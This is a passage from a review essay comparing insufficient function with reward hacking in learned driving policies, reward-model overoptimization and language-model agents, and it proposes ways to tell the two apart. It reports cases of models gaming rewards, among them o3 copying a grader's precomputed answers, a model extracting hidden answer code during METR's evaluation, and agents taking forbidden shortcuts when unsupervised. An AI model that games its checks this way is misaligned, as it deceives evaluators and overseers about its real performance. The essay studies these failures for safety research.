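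Sisask and colleagues corrected the physics by drawing a value of μ between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle and making a car that entered a bend too fast run wide. They also hid the value from the policy, so it could not learn to drive exactly at the limit of each car's grip. As published, the penalty for uncomfortable driving would have been a weak substitute, because it is the same for any acceleration above 3 m/s². The policy would lose at most 0.2 points for two seconds of impossible cornering, less than the reward for one waypoint.

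Early policies also steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. The training simulator had carried out each steering and acceleration command exactly, whereas CARLA's cars respond in a more complicated way. To fix this, Sisask and colleagues multiplied every command in training by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1, fixed for each vehicle. A request for 10 degrees of steering might produce 9 or 11, so the policy had to learn to correct its course as it drove. They call this variation crucial for driving in CARLA at all.

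The steering problem looks more like an ordinary simulator error than an exploit. The policies had never trained with a car that responded differently, and nothing suggests that they sought out situations where exact steering gave them an unfair advantage. Gigaflow also varied how its cars responded, but its policy received the factors as inputs.

### Red lights and the oncoming lane

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by the Transformer in CARLA. In about 84 percent of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed from green through yellow to red. Their own simulator penalized a car only for touching the line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car is past the line but not yet fully inside the junction when the light turns red. The researchers believe this difference explains these violations.

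If so, the violations are weak evidence about the policy's ability, since it had followed the rule it was trained on. They are not a clear case of reward hacking either, because a driver with no interest in the penalty might cross the line at the same moment. The training and test requirements differed. Under SOTIF, one could call that an insufficiency of specification, provided the car should follow CARLA's rule. Driving benchmarks do not agree on such rules. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while the nuPlan benchmark does not penalize it and rewards the resulting progress.

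The remaining 16 percent, or about 18 violations, were reward hacking. The simulated stop line covered only the lane that entered the junction. The car moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty. The manoeuvre required good control of the car, and detecting the traffic light more accurately would not have prevented it.

In a rough calculation from the published reward, with all weights at their maximum, the car loses 1 point for crossing the line on red and about 0.25 points per second for driving against the lane. A detour of less than four seconds therefore loses fewer points than crossing the line, assuming the simulator measures the car's direction relative to the oncoming lane while the car is in it. The calculation does not show that the detour beats waiting, which depends on how much more weight training gives to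 early rewards than to later ones and on whether there is oncoming traffic.

Many drivers in training faced an even smaller penalty for the detour, because in half of all cases the simulator drew the weight for wrong-way driving from a range that capped the penalty at 0.025 points per second. One network controlled all the drivers, so a manoeuvre that benefited drivers with low penalties may have carried over to the stricter test settings. Sisask and colleagues did not test this possibility. As a remedy, they propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car uses.

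The result is harder to explain because Gigaflow had almost no red-light violations in CARLA, although Sisask and colleagues believe that its traffic lights and reward were very similar to theirs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to 10 seconds in training so that running one would not be worthwhile, but the lights in the Tartu simulator had the same limit. Gigaflow also trained for much longer, which should have given it more opportunity to find the detour.

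The maps may explain part of the difference. Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, so its stop lines may have matched the places where CARLA checks for violations. Gigaflow's penalty for driving against traffic may also have been larger relative to its red-light penalty. Neither explanation has direct evidence, and confirming either would require an experiment that changed one of these features at a time.

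### Stop signs and right of way

The policies also drove past many stop signs. Here the training reward had no penalty at all, because the Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common in the city, so Sisask and colleagues treated every such line as a yield line, where a car needs to stop only if it has to let someone pass. They watched recordings of 117 violations in CARLA:

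| What happened | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| No other vehicle was there, or none that the car had to interact with | 62 percent |
| The car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24 percent |
| The car did not stop and created a dangerous situation | 14 percent |

Most of these cars did roughly what their designers had intended for Tartu, although they broke the rule in CARLA. They used no detour or trick, since there was no penalty to avoid. The dangerous 14 percent, about 16 cases, differ because a car that yields properly would have stopped in those too. The reward penalized collisions but not forcing another driver to brake.

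A separate test on the Tartu map shows what the policy had learned instead of the rule. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. The Transformer drove both cars. They never collided, but in 59 percent of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have yielded. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one encounter.

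Two copies of a policy can avoid each other by following any shared convention, and the collision penalty does not favour the one in the traffic code. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. In tests with pedestrians, the policy also avoided collisions without following the usual rule. It stopped for 39 percent of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it passed behind them in 71 percent of cases, stopped in 14 percent and drove across in front of them in 15 percent. Passing behind a pedestrian is safe in a simulator where pedestrians never stop or turn back, but real pedestrians sometimes do.

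*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports a similar dependence on familiar traffic. Planners trained by self-play almost never caused collisions among vehicles driven by policies like their own, but they did worse in traffic that followed a fixed formula for keeping distance. Gigaflow's designers tried to prevent such dependence during training by occasionally blinding up to 5 percent of drivers to other vehicles and having up to 10 percent brake sharply for no reason.

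This dependence is hard to assign to one hazard. A policy that cannot cope with an uncooperative driver lacks an ability it needs on real roads, which is a performance insufficiency. But the other drivers are also part of the simulation, and a policy that gains time by pulling out in front of them is relying on an unrealistic feature of that simulation. The recordings show the dependence but not which description fits better.

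### Blocked cars, tight turns and collisions

Many cars never finished their routes in CARLA. Some turned the wrong way at a junction, often when stopped vehicles blocked the path to the next waypoint. In one example, a car began a right turn towards its waypoint and then swerved back to the main road. Others got stuck when they pulled out to pass the vehicle in front and met an oncoming vehicle. The car would brake in time to avoid a crash, but then neither vehicle would give way.

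Some cars stopped in the middle of tight turns although they had room to continue. Sisask and colleagues suspect that the training map had no turns like these. Gigaflow, by contrast, had trained on versions of the CARLA maps. This is the clearest performance insufficiency in the study, because a stopped car reaches no more waypoints and so fails by the training reward as well as by what the designers wanted.

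The Transformer's record on collisions was better and broadly similar to Gigaflow's. It was involved in 15 collisions with vehicles on the three sets of CARLA routes:

| Collision | Number |
|---|---|
| Side-swipe | 5 |
| Car in the oncoming lane while passing another vehicle | 3 |
| Another vehicle hit the car from behind | 3 |
| Car failed to yield at a four-way stop | 2 |
| Another vehicle drove into the oncoming lane | 1 |
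| Vehicles already overlapped when the route started | 1 |

At least the last two are not evidence about the policy's driving. The only collision with a pedestrian happened when CARLA placed the pedestrian on the road just in front of the car. The cars also hit light poles, which Sisask and colleagues had left out of the policy's inputs. CARLA gives only a rectangular outline for each pole, and the outline extends over the lane, so including it would have made a clear lane look blocked. Because the policy received no information about the poles, neither better driving skill nor a better reward would have let it avoid them.

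Results were worse in Waymax, a simulator that starts from recordings of real traffic. The Transformer collided in 2.20 percent of scenarios and Deep Sets in 4.32 percent, compared with 0.43 percent for Gigaflow. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures, including cases in which the car left the road. In 18 percent, the car drove too close to the road edge, and in another 14 percent it turned away from the edge so sharply that its rear end hit the edge. Both look like poor judgement of space. In 20 percent, the simulator had placed a vehicle directly in front of the car or even inside it.

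The random penalty weights give some further evidence about which failures came from incentives. In late training, 8 percent of collisions involved two drivers who both had a collision weight below 0.1, although such pairs made up only 1 percent of all pairs. The same network drove everyone, so a general lack of skill cannot explain this excess, and the low penalty weakened the incentive to avoid crashes. Drivers with a very low weight also left the road more often, but above a weight of 0.25 a higher penalty made no further difference. The remaining departures from the road may therefore reflect the network's limits, or situations in which hitting the edge was already unavoidable.

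### Does the better driver game the reward more?

The CARLA results seem to suggest that a more capable policy exploits its reward more. The Transformer completed more of its routes than Deep Sets and had more red-light violations on all three sets:

| Routes | Network | Driving score (out of 100) | Route completed | Red-light violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Deep Sets | 30 | 56 percent | 1.18 |
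| | Transformer | 29 | 84 percent | 2.20 |
| | Gigaflow | 93 | 97 percent | 0.01 |
| LAV | Deep Sets | 27 | 52 percent | 1.12 |
| | Transformer | 17 | 80 percent | 3.66 |
| | Gigaflow | 99 | 99 percent | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | Deep Sets | 18 | 36 percent | 0.18 |
| | Transformer | 23 | 67 percent | 2.82 |
| | Gigaflow | 92 | 99 percent | 0.04 |

Sisask and colleagues do not give the unit of the violation rates. The rates are probably per kilometre driven, because the same results include a rate of 1.36 for blocked cars, and a car can hardly become permanently blocked more than once on a route. If so, the Transformer's rates are not higher simply because it drove further. But a rate per kilometre does not account for how many traffic lights each car reached, and a car that gets stuck before the first junction cannot run a red light.

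Sisask and colleagues write that cars left their route in 45 percent of scenarios and became blocked in 17 percent, yet these rates are higher for blocking than for leaving the route for both of their networks on every set. The mismatch is unexplained, but one possible reason is that the rates are averages over routes, so that a car that gets stuck after 100 metres would count as 10 blockages per kilometre.

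Most of the Transformer's red-light violations were not reward hacking. If detours round the stop line made up 16 percent of them on each of the three sets, the Transformer's detour rate would be about 0.35 on Leaderboard 1.0, 0.59 on LAV and 0.45 on Longest6. Sisask and colleagues inspected only the Transformer's red-light violations, so the share for Deep Sets could be anything from none to all. Its detour rate could be as high as 1.18 on Leaderboard 1.0 and 1.12 on LAV, well above the Transformer's estimated rates. It must be lower only on Longest6, because Deep Sets had so few violations there in total.

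The Transformer may not have been the better driver. It completed more of each route and hit fewer vehicles, but its overall driving score, which also accounts for violations, was higher only on Longest6. It also committed more violations than Deep Sets after training on a tenth as much driving, which does not fit the idea that more practice leads to more gaming. Gigaflow was by far the best driver and had the fewest violations. The comparison cannot settle how ability affects gaming, because each network has only one published training run and the networks differ in several ways.

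### Cars that stand still for different reasons

Standing still shows how the same behaviour can have opposite causes. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) built a generator of simulated traffic that users can adjust to produce particular driving styles. It learned from recorded traffic rather than by self-play. One setting uses a speed score that falls as a vehicle moves faster, so raising the score should make the driving somewhat calmer.

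In an early version, 76 percent of the vehicles steered in this way stalled, moving less than 10 centimetres per time step. Their average speed fell to 61 percent of the speed in the recordings, compared with 95 percent in the final version. But the score responded six times as strongly in the early version, so anyone who looked only at the score would have preferred that version. Lu and colleagues call this reward hacking and recommend always checking how many vehicles stall when reading the score.

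Cars can also freeze because training has failed. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained cars that earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. They warn of the same problem early in training that Knox and colleagues discussed. Cars driving at random hit something far more often than they reach a goal, so they learn to accelerate less and stop heading for their goals.

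But a car that drives well scores 1, so a frozen car does badly even by its own reward. Cornelisse and colleagues recommend enough random exploration early in training for the cars to reach some goals by accident. Their cars eventually reached 99.8 percent of their goals in scenes they had not trained on. More exploration would not have helped the stalled vehicles in Lu and colleagues' generator, because a stationary vehicle already got the best possible speed score.

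## What greater capability does to each hazard

As learned systems improve, hazards of insufficient function should shrink, because a better detector misses fewer pedestrians. Hazards of excess optimization should grow, since a wider search finds more of the exploits in a flawed reward, as the one-in-a-million calculation suggested. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by deliberately varying capability, and the results support it in some settings and contradict it in others.

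In these studies, "capability" can mean the number of parameters in a network, the length of its training, the precision of its sensors and actions, or its score on a general test. These do not always rise together, and they can affect the same flaw differently.

### Larger networks and nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards, trained policies on them, and scored each policy by a "true reward" that represented the intended objective. They repeated this with networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

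| Simulation | True reward | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes and little acceleration | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| | | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| | | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| | | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Health cost counts too little | No |
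| | | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Points and smooth movement | Smooth movement counts too little | No |
| | | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Diabetes | Low expected cost to the patient | Health risk replaces cost | Yes, gradually |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, suddenly for four of them. Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights did harm, compared with three of the four that measured the wrong quantity, but nine cases are too few to establish a rule.

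The traffic simulation includes a highway merge, where cars on a slip road join a busy main road. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars, and the policy controls the acceleration of the rest. When the proxy was average speed, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the main road slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

A hypothetical example shows why this scores well. Suppose 19 cars are on the main road and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 travel at 90 km/h. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 108 km/h, and the average speed of all 20 is higher, at about 103 km/h. Over 3 kilometres, merging gives everyone a commute of 120 seconds. Stopping cuts this to 100 seconds for 19 drivers, but if the twentieth takes ten minutes, the average commute is 125 seconds. A longer wait would raise the average commute further but leave the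 average speed unchanged.

Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a *phase transition*. A team that had tested only small networks would have seen cars merging normally and had little sign of what larger networks would do. The paper does not explain why the small networks failed to find the trick, which is a little puzzling because stopping a car takes little skill.

The researchers varied three other kinds of capability. Finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward in traffic while the proxy stayed roughly level. More infection testing, which gave the COVID-19 policy more accurate information, lowered the true reward slightly. An engineer worried about insufficient function would normally count both changes as improvements. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the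 true one, although larger networks had not lowered it with the same proxy.

Some of these "true" rewards are debatable. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so an avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, which is bad for a patient who struggles to pay, but a doctor might still prefer it. True reward fell by the chosen measure, but this is a different kind of failure from a car that never leaves the slip road.

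### A flawed reward that stayed harmless

In Riverraid, the player flies a plane over a river and scores points mainly by destroying enemies. One proxy instead rewarded the policy for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so the game score rose along with the proxy. The skill that the flawed reward encouraged also helped with the intended objective.

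Some policies earned this reward another way, by using a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on. They survived without shooting or flying. This is model exploitation, like that of Sims's twitching creatures. Pan and colleagues do not report whether larger networks found the bug more often.

They also checked whether hacking happened only where the proxy was an obviously poor measure. Over 30 episodes per policy, the proxy and the true reward usually had a strong positive correlation, even where training on the proxy did harm. Only the highway merge with average speed as its proxy had a negative correlation. As with the NAVSIM score, a positive correlation may not survive further training. Correlations were lower for trained policies than for policies that had completed less than 1 percent of their training.

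Because the sudden changes came with little warning, Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector is given a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must judge, without seeing the true reward, whether another policy is problematic. The collection contains 74 policies, 38 of them problematic, which one of the researchers labelled by their true reward. The trusted policies came from small or medium-sized networks. In the merging task that rewarded average speed, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units.

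The first detectors ran the unknown policy, compared its likely actions with the trusted policy's in the same situations, and flagged large differences as suspicious. Pan and colleagues measured how often a detector would rank a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The best result was 88.9 percent, on a traffic task. Every detector they reported scored below 60 percent on at least one task, and one scored only 45.2 percent on the COVID-19 task. One likely difficulty is that a policy can also differ from a small trusted network because it is better.

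### When the reward is itself a learned model

People wrote the rewards in those experiments as formulas, but language models often train on a reward calculated by another network, the *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. A reward model that judges badly has a performance insufficiency, and the policy can exploit its mistakes, so insufficient function in one component makes excess optimization possible in another.

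Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimized answers against the smaller models in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself.

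They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the new distribution of answers is from the original one. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score R follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes the early gain from optimization, and β describes how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5 with a gold score of 1.25. Since the KL divergence d² for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, reaching this peak means choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 60,000 would lower the gold score to about 1.16, even though the winning answer would score higher with the reward model. Gao and colleagues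 proposed the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so policies could optimize against them for longer before the gold score fell. A more capable reward model therefore reduced the hazard, while a more capable policy made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes, and they warned that a much more capable policy might actively manipulate its reward model, which their experiments could not capture.

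Later work confirms the general shape of the curves more clearly than it confirms the result about policy size. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. In those methods, models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as answer length, so having less capacity made one kind of exploit worse.

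*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes a different formula, in which performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no gain. Raising that ceiling is expensive, because doubling log M means squaring M. A team with 100,000 comparisons would need 10 billion, and performance would improve by a factor of only about 1.4.

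Policy size mattered more in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against reward models that write out their judgments. When the reward model gave only a verdict, larger policies did better throughout. When the reward model reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for the policy half its size. The two smallest policies were still near their peaks when the recorded training ended. Larger policies may have exploited the reward model's weaknesses sooner, although the paper identifies no mechanism. The paper also measures optimization in training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

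A larger reward model is not always harder to fool. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of good and hacked answers, and they preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 percent of cases on average. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than two models from another family with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. These models also differed in their training, whereas Gao and colleagues compared models that differed only in size.

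### Failures that repeat and failures that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable language models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of the answers around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the study's term for the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered.

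The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Failures became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because hard questions cause both longer reasoning and less consistent answers. But when Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning were also less consistent, though about equally accurate.

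The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

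Averaging E attempts reduces the variance to 1/E of its value for a single attempt and leaves the bias unchanged. This is more useful for exam questions than for driving, because a car cannot go through the same junction several times and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future systems on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They base this on the balance of variance and bias in errors, but bias can come from insufficient function as well as from excess optimization, so their conclusion doesn't show that insufficient function will matter more. For example, the car whose radar has too narrow a view brakes late on every bend. This error is pure bias, though nothing in the system's design aims at a wrong goal.

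A short calculation, which is not in the study, shows how far the two distinctions are from matching. Let an attempt score 1 if it does what the designers want and 0 if it fails, and let it fail with probability p. The average score is 1 − p, so the bias is p in size and its square is p². The variance is p(1 − p). Together they make an error of p, of which variance contributes the share

p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p.

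| Failure | How often it occurs | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|
| A detector misses people in dark clothing | Every time | 0 |
| A detector misses people in dark clothing | 1 time in 10 | 0.9 |
| A policy exploits its reward | Every time | 0 |
| A policy exploits its reward | 1 time in 10 | 0.9 |

The share depends only on how often the failure occurs, whatever its cause. Hägele and colleagues mostly used finer scores than pass or fail, so their numbers would differ, but scatter alone would still not be enough to identify the cause.

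They are aware of part of this problem. In their discussion they split bias again, into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They believe that their tasks had no meaningful flaw of the second kind, but they worry that such a flaw, where it exists, would come to dominate the error as greater capability removed the other sources of error. Their measurements are therefore mainly about insufficient function and are no reason to expect less reward hacking.

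### Training the same models with and without a gap

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to comparing the two hazards directly. It adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small games from 2017, so that language models can play them as text. In five games, the reward the model receives differs from a hidden reward for what the designers want. In the other four, the two rewards are identical, so a failure there cannot come from a gap between them.

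Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters were trained on two games of each kind. Before training, all four scored near the minimum in these games and showed no such gap between observed and hidden reward, so the gaps below arose during training.

| Game | Are the two rewards different? | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | Yes | Models of every size moved back and forth over one rewarded tile instead of completing laps |
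| Absent Supervisor | Yes | Models took a forbidden shortcut that costs nothing when no supervisor is present |
| Distributional Shift | No | Models of every size learned to cope with a changed layout |
| Island Navigation | No | Models with up to 7 billion parameters walked into the water; one run with 14 billion reached the goal |

In Absent Supervisor, two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the rewards were about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrowing, but it is about 15 in both cases by their rounded figures, and they stopped training the larger model before it had settled. The larger model earned more hidden reward, which is the designers' measure, but still kept the exploit.

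In Boat Race, a much simplified relative of CoastRunners, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. A far larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game and earned an observed reward of about 24 and a hidden reward of about 48. If the episodes were equally long, looping earned nearly as much observed reward as racing, so training gave the models little incentive to switch. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to the smaller models' initial competence, since a model that finds a rewarding tile immediately may never try a full lap.

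Some low scores in these games did not come from gaming the reward. The instructions never mentioned laps, and when the researchers told another Qwen3 model to complete them, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. In Island Navigation, the smaller models apparently mistook water for the goal. A model loses a point with every step, so drowning quickly scores better than wandering, but reaching the goal scores better than either. Training got stuck even though the reward was right, as it did with the beginner cars that learn to stand still. One run at 14 billion parameters succeeded, but other runs at that size did not reproduce the result, so it is only weak evidence that larger models avoid this problem.

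### Similar ability, different rates of cheating

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on longer tasks such as processing data and searching logs. Each task had an honest solution, but the files also contained shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of the grading program's precomputed answers and copied them with two commands, instead of the roughly eight that an honest solution takes.

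The closest comparison is between two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. Both have 671 billion parameters and the same initial training, so size cannot explain the difference. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Thaman cautions that the two training procedures also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

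*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, calls the DeepSeek result suggestive evidence about one family of models. It declines to infer a general effect of scale from differences in hacking rates between models, because their training, prompts and tasks also differ. Thaman's figures support this caution. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed similar shares of tasks, 88.5 and 87.9 percent, but their exploit rates were 0 and 11.8 percent. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploitation, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.26.

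Other studies find less hacking in stronger models. *SpecBench* (2026) compared how well coding agents' programs did on tests the agents could see and on hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. But a weak model can also produce this gap by writing an incomplete program, so the measure probably mixes the two hazards. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less hacking in larger models, up to 32 billion parameters. The lowest rate was still 11.9 percent, with a reward that took the answer's content into account. A reward based only on the outcome still steered even the largest model in the wrong direction.

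*EvilGenie* (2025) also found that hacking declined with ability among Anthropic's reasoning models, but it found no significant trend over time across all the models it tested. It could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks. Thaman's results are consistent with that possibility. When he made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from 0 to 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, although the second increase is too small to be reliable by itself. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar rise with difficulty for most of its models and games.

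Harder tasks can also reduce hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found less hacking on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, and suggests that the hacks themselves were harder to carry out. A harder task may make cheating more attractive or infeasible, depending on whether the legitimate solution or the hack has become harder.

### A measure of capability that depends on the cheating

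Comparisons like these assume that researchers can measure capability separately from hacking. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had trouble doing so with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

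| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its best competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR reports changing no conclusions as a result.

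The scoring rule can by itself make hacking seem to rise or fall with capability. Counting cheats as failures makes a model that often cheats look weaker than it is, so hacking seems to decline with capability. Counting them as successes has the opposite effect. *SpecBench* partly avoided this problem by measuring capability with a separate test of general knowledge. *EvilGenie* measured it by the share of programming problems a model solved, so its downward trend is more open to doubt.

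### When more capability helps

The results are easier to reconcile if one compares H, the highest proxy score a policy can get by doing what its designers want, with X, the highest it can get through an exploit. None of these studies uses this comparison, and it simplifies how training works a good deal. Training tends to favour the exploit if X is greater than H and the search can reach the exploit. Greater capability can raise either score or bring an existing exploit within reach.

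On the highway, stopping the car earned more reward than merging, and only the larger networks did it. The smaller networks were safer because they were less capable, so improving them made them less safe. In the pacifist version of Riverraid, better flying raised H, and the frozen plane was the only exploit that competed with it. Thaman's harder tasks lowered H by making honest work more laborious but left X unchanged, and the models cheated more.

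So the effect of capability depends on whether a gap exists, whether the policy can reach it, and whether training rewards the behaviour that uses it, none of which can be determined from a parameter count. Distributional Shift had no gap between its rewards, and training made the models better at it. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had similar ability and the same shortcuts available, so the difference between them most likely comes from what their training had rewarded.

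Greater capability reduces hazards of insufficient function when they come from poor performance on tasks it improves, but it does not fill in missing requirements. A more accurate classifier in the Tempe car, for example, would not have removed Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking.

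## Telling the two hazards apart and reducing each

A self-driving car can run a red light because its detector missed the light or because it has learned a manoeuvre that its reward does not penalize. An engineer needs to find the cause before choosing a remedy.

### Comparing scores

A diagnosis can start from a policy's proxy score in the simulator where it trained, its proxy score on a real machine or in an independent simulator, and how well it does what its designers want. This procedure combines ideas from the two literatures and is not an established method in either.

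| Proxy score in training | Proxy score elsewhere | Performance on the intended objective | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Insufficient function |
| High | High | Low | Reward hacking |
| High | Low | Low | Model exploitation or ordinary simulation error |
| Low | Low or high | High | A test or reward that counts good behaviour as failure |

Calling a score "high" or "low" requires a reference, such as the score of a human or a hand-written program on the same task. A score can also be suspiciously high, as Feldt realized when nearly perfect aircraft brakes appeared almost at once.

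The comparison works better for one type of failure at a time than for a policy's average scores, because a single policy can fail in several ways, as the one in Tartu did. It also cannot separate model exploitation from ordinary simulation error, since both give a high score in training and a low one elsewhere. Low scores everywhere may mean that the policy cannot do the task, or only that its training got stuck, as with cars that stop moving before they have ever reached a goal.

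### Changing one thing at a time

The easiest change is to train for longer. If the policy only lacked practice, its proxy score and its performance on the intended objective should both rise. If it is exploiting a gap between the proxy and the intended objective, its proxy score should rise or stay high while its performance on the intended objective stays low or falls. A short extension can be misleading, because both measures may rise together for a long time before they diverge, as they did with one of the Riverraid rewards.

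Closing the suspected gap in the reward is a more specific test. In Tartu, engineers could add the proposed penalty for driving through a junction on red and retrain the policy. If the car now waits, the missing penalty was the cause. If it crosses the stop line on red, either the penalty is still too small or the car cannot stop in time. Applying the corrected reward to old recordings takes less work, but it only shows how many points the policy earned through the gap, not how it would behave once the gap was closed. Retraining may also produce a different exploit, so a new failure after retraining does not prove a lack of skill.

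Altering one simulator parameter can help distinguish model exploitation from ordinary simulation error. If the simulated friction is slightly wrong, performance should usually change gradually as engineers adjust the friction. A policy that relies on a particular error should lose much of its score as soon as engineers correct it. This is only a rule of thumb, since a car driving close to the limit of its grip can also fail abruptly.

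Repeating a training run shows how much of a difference is due to chance. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models ten times with each of eight training plans and recorded when reward hacking became dominant. The typical timing in five runs of a plan differed from that in the other five by about 24 percent on average. An engineer who changes a reward and sees hacking start 20 percent later in a single run therefore has very little evidence that the change caused the delay.

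### Correct placements counted as failures

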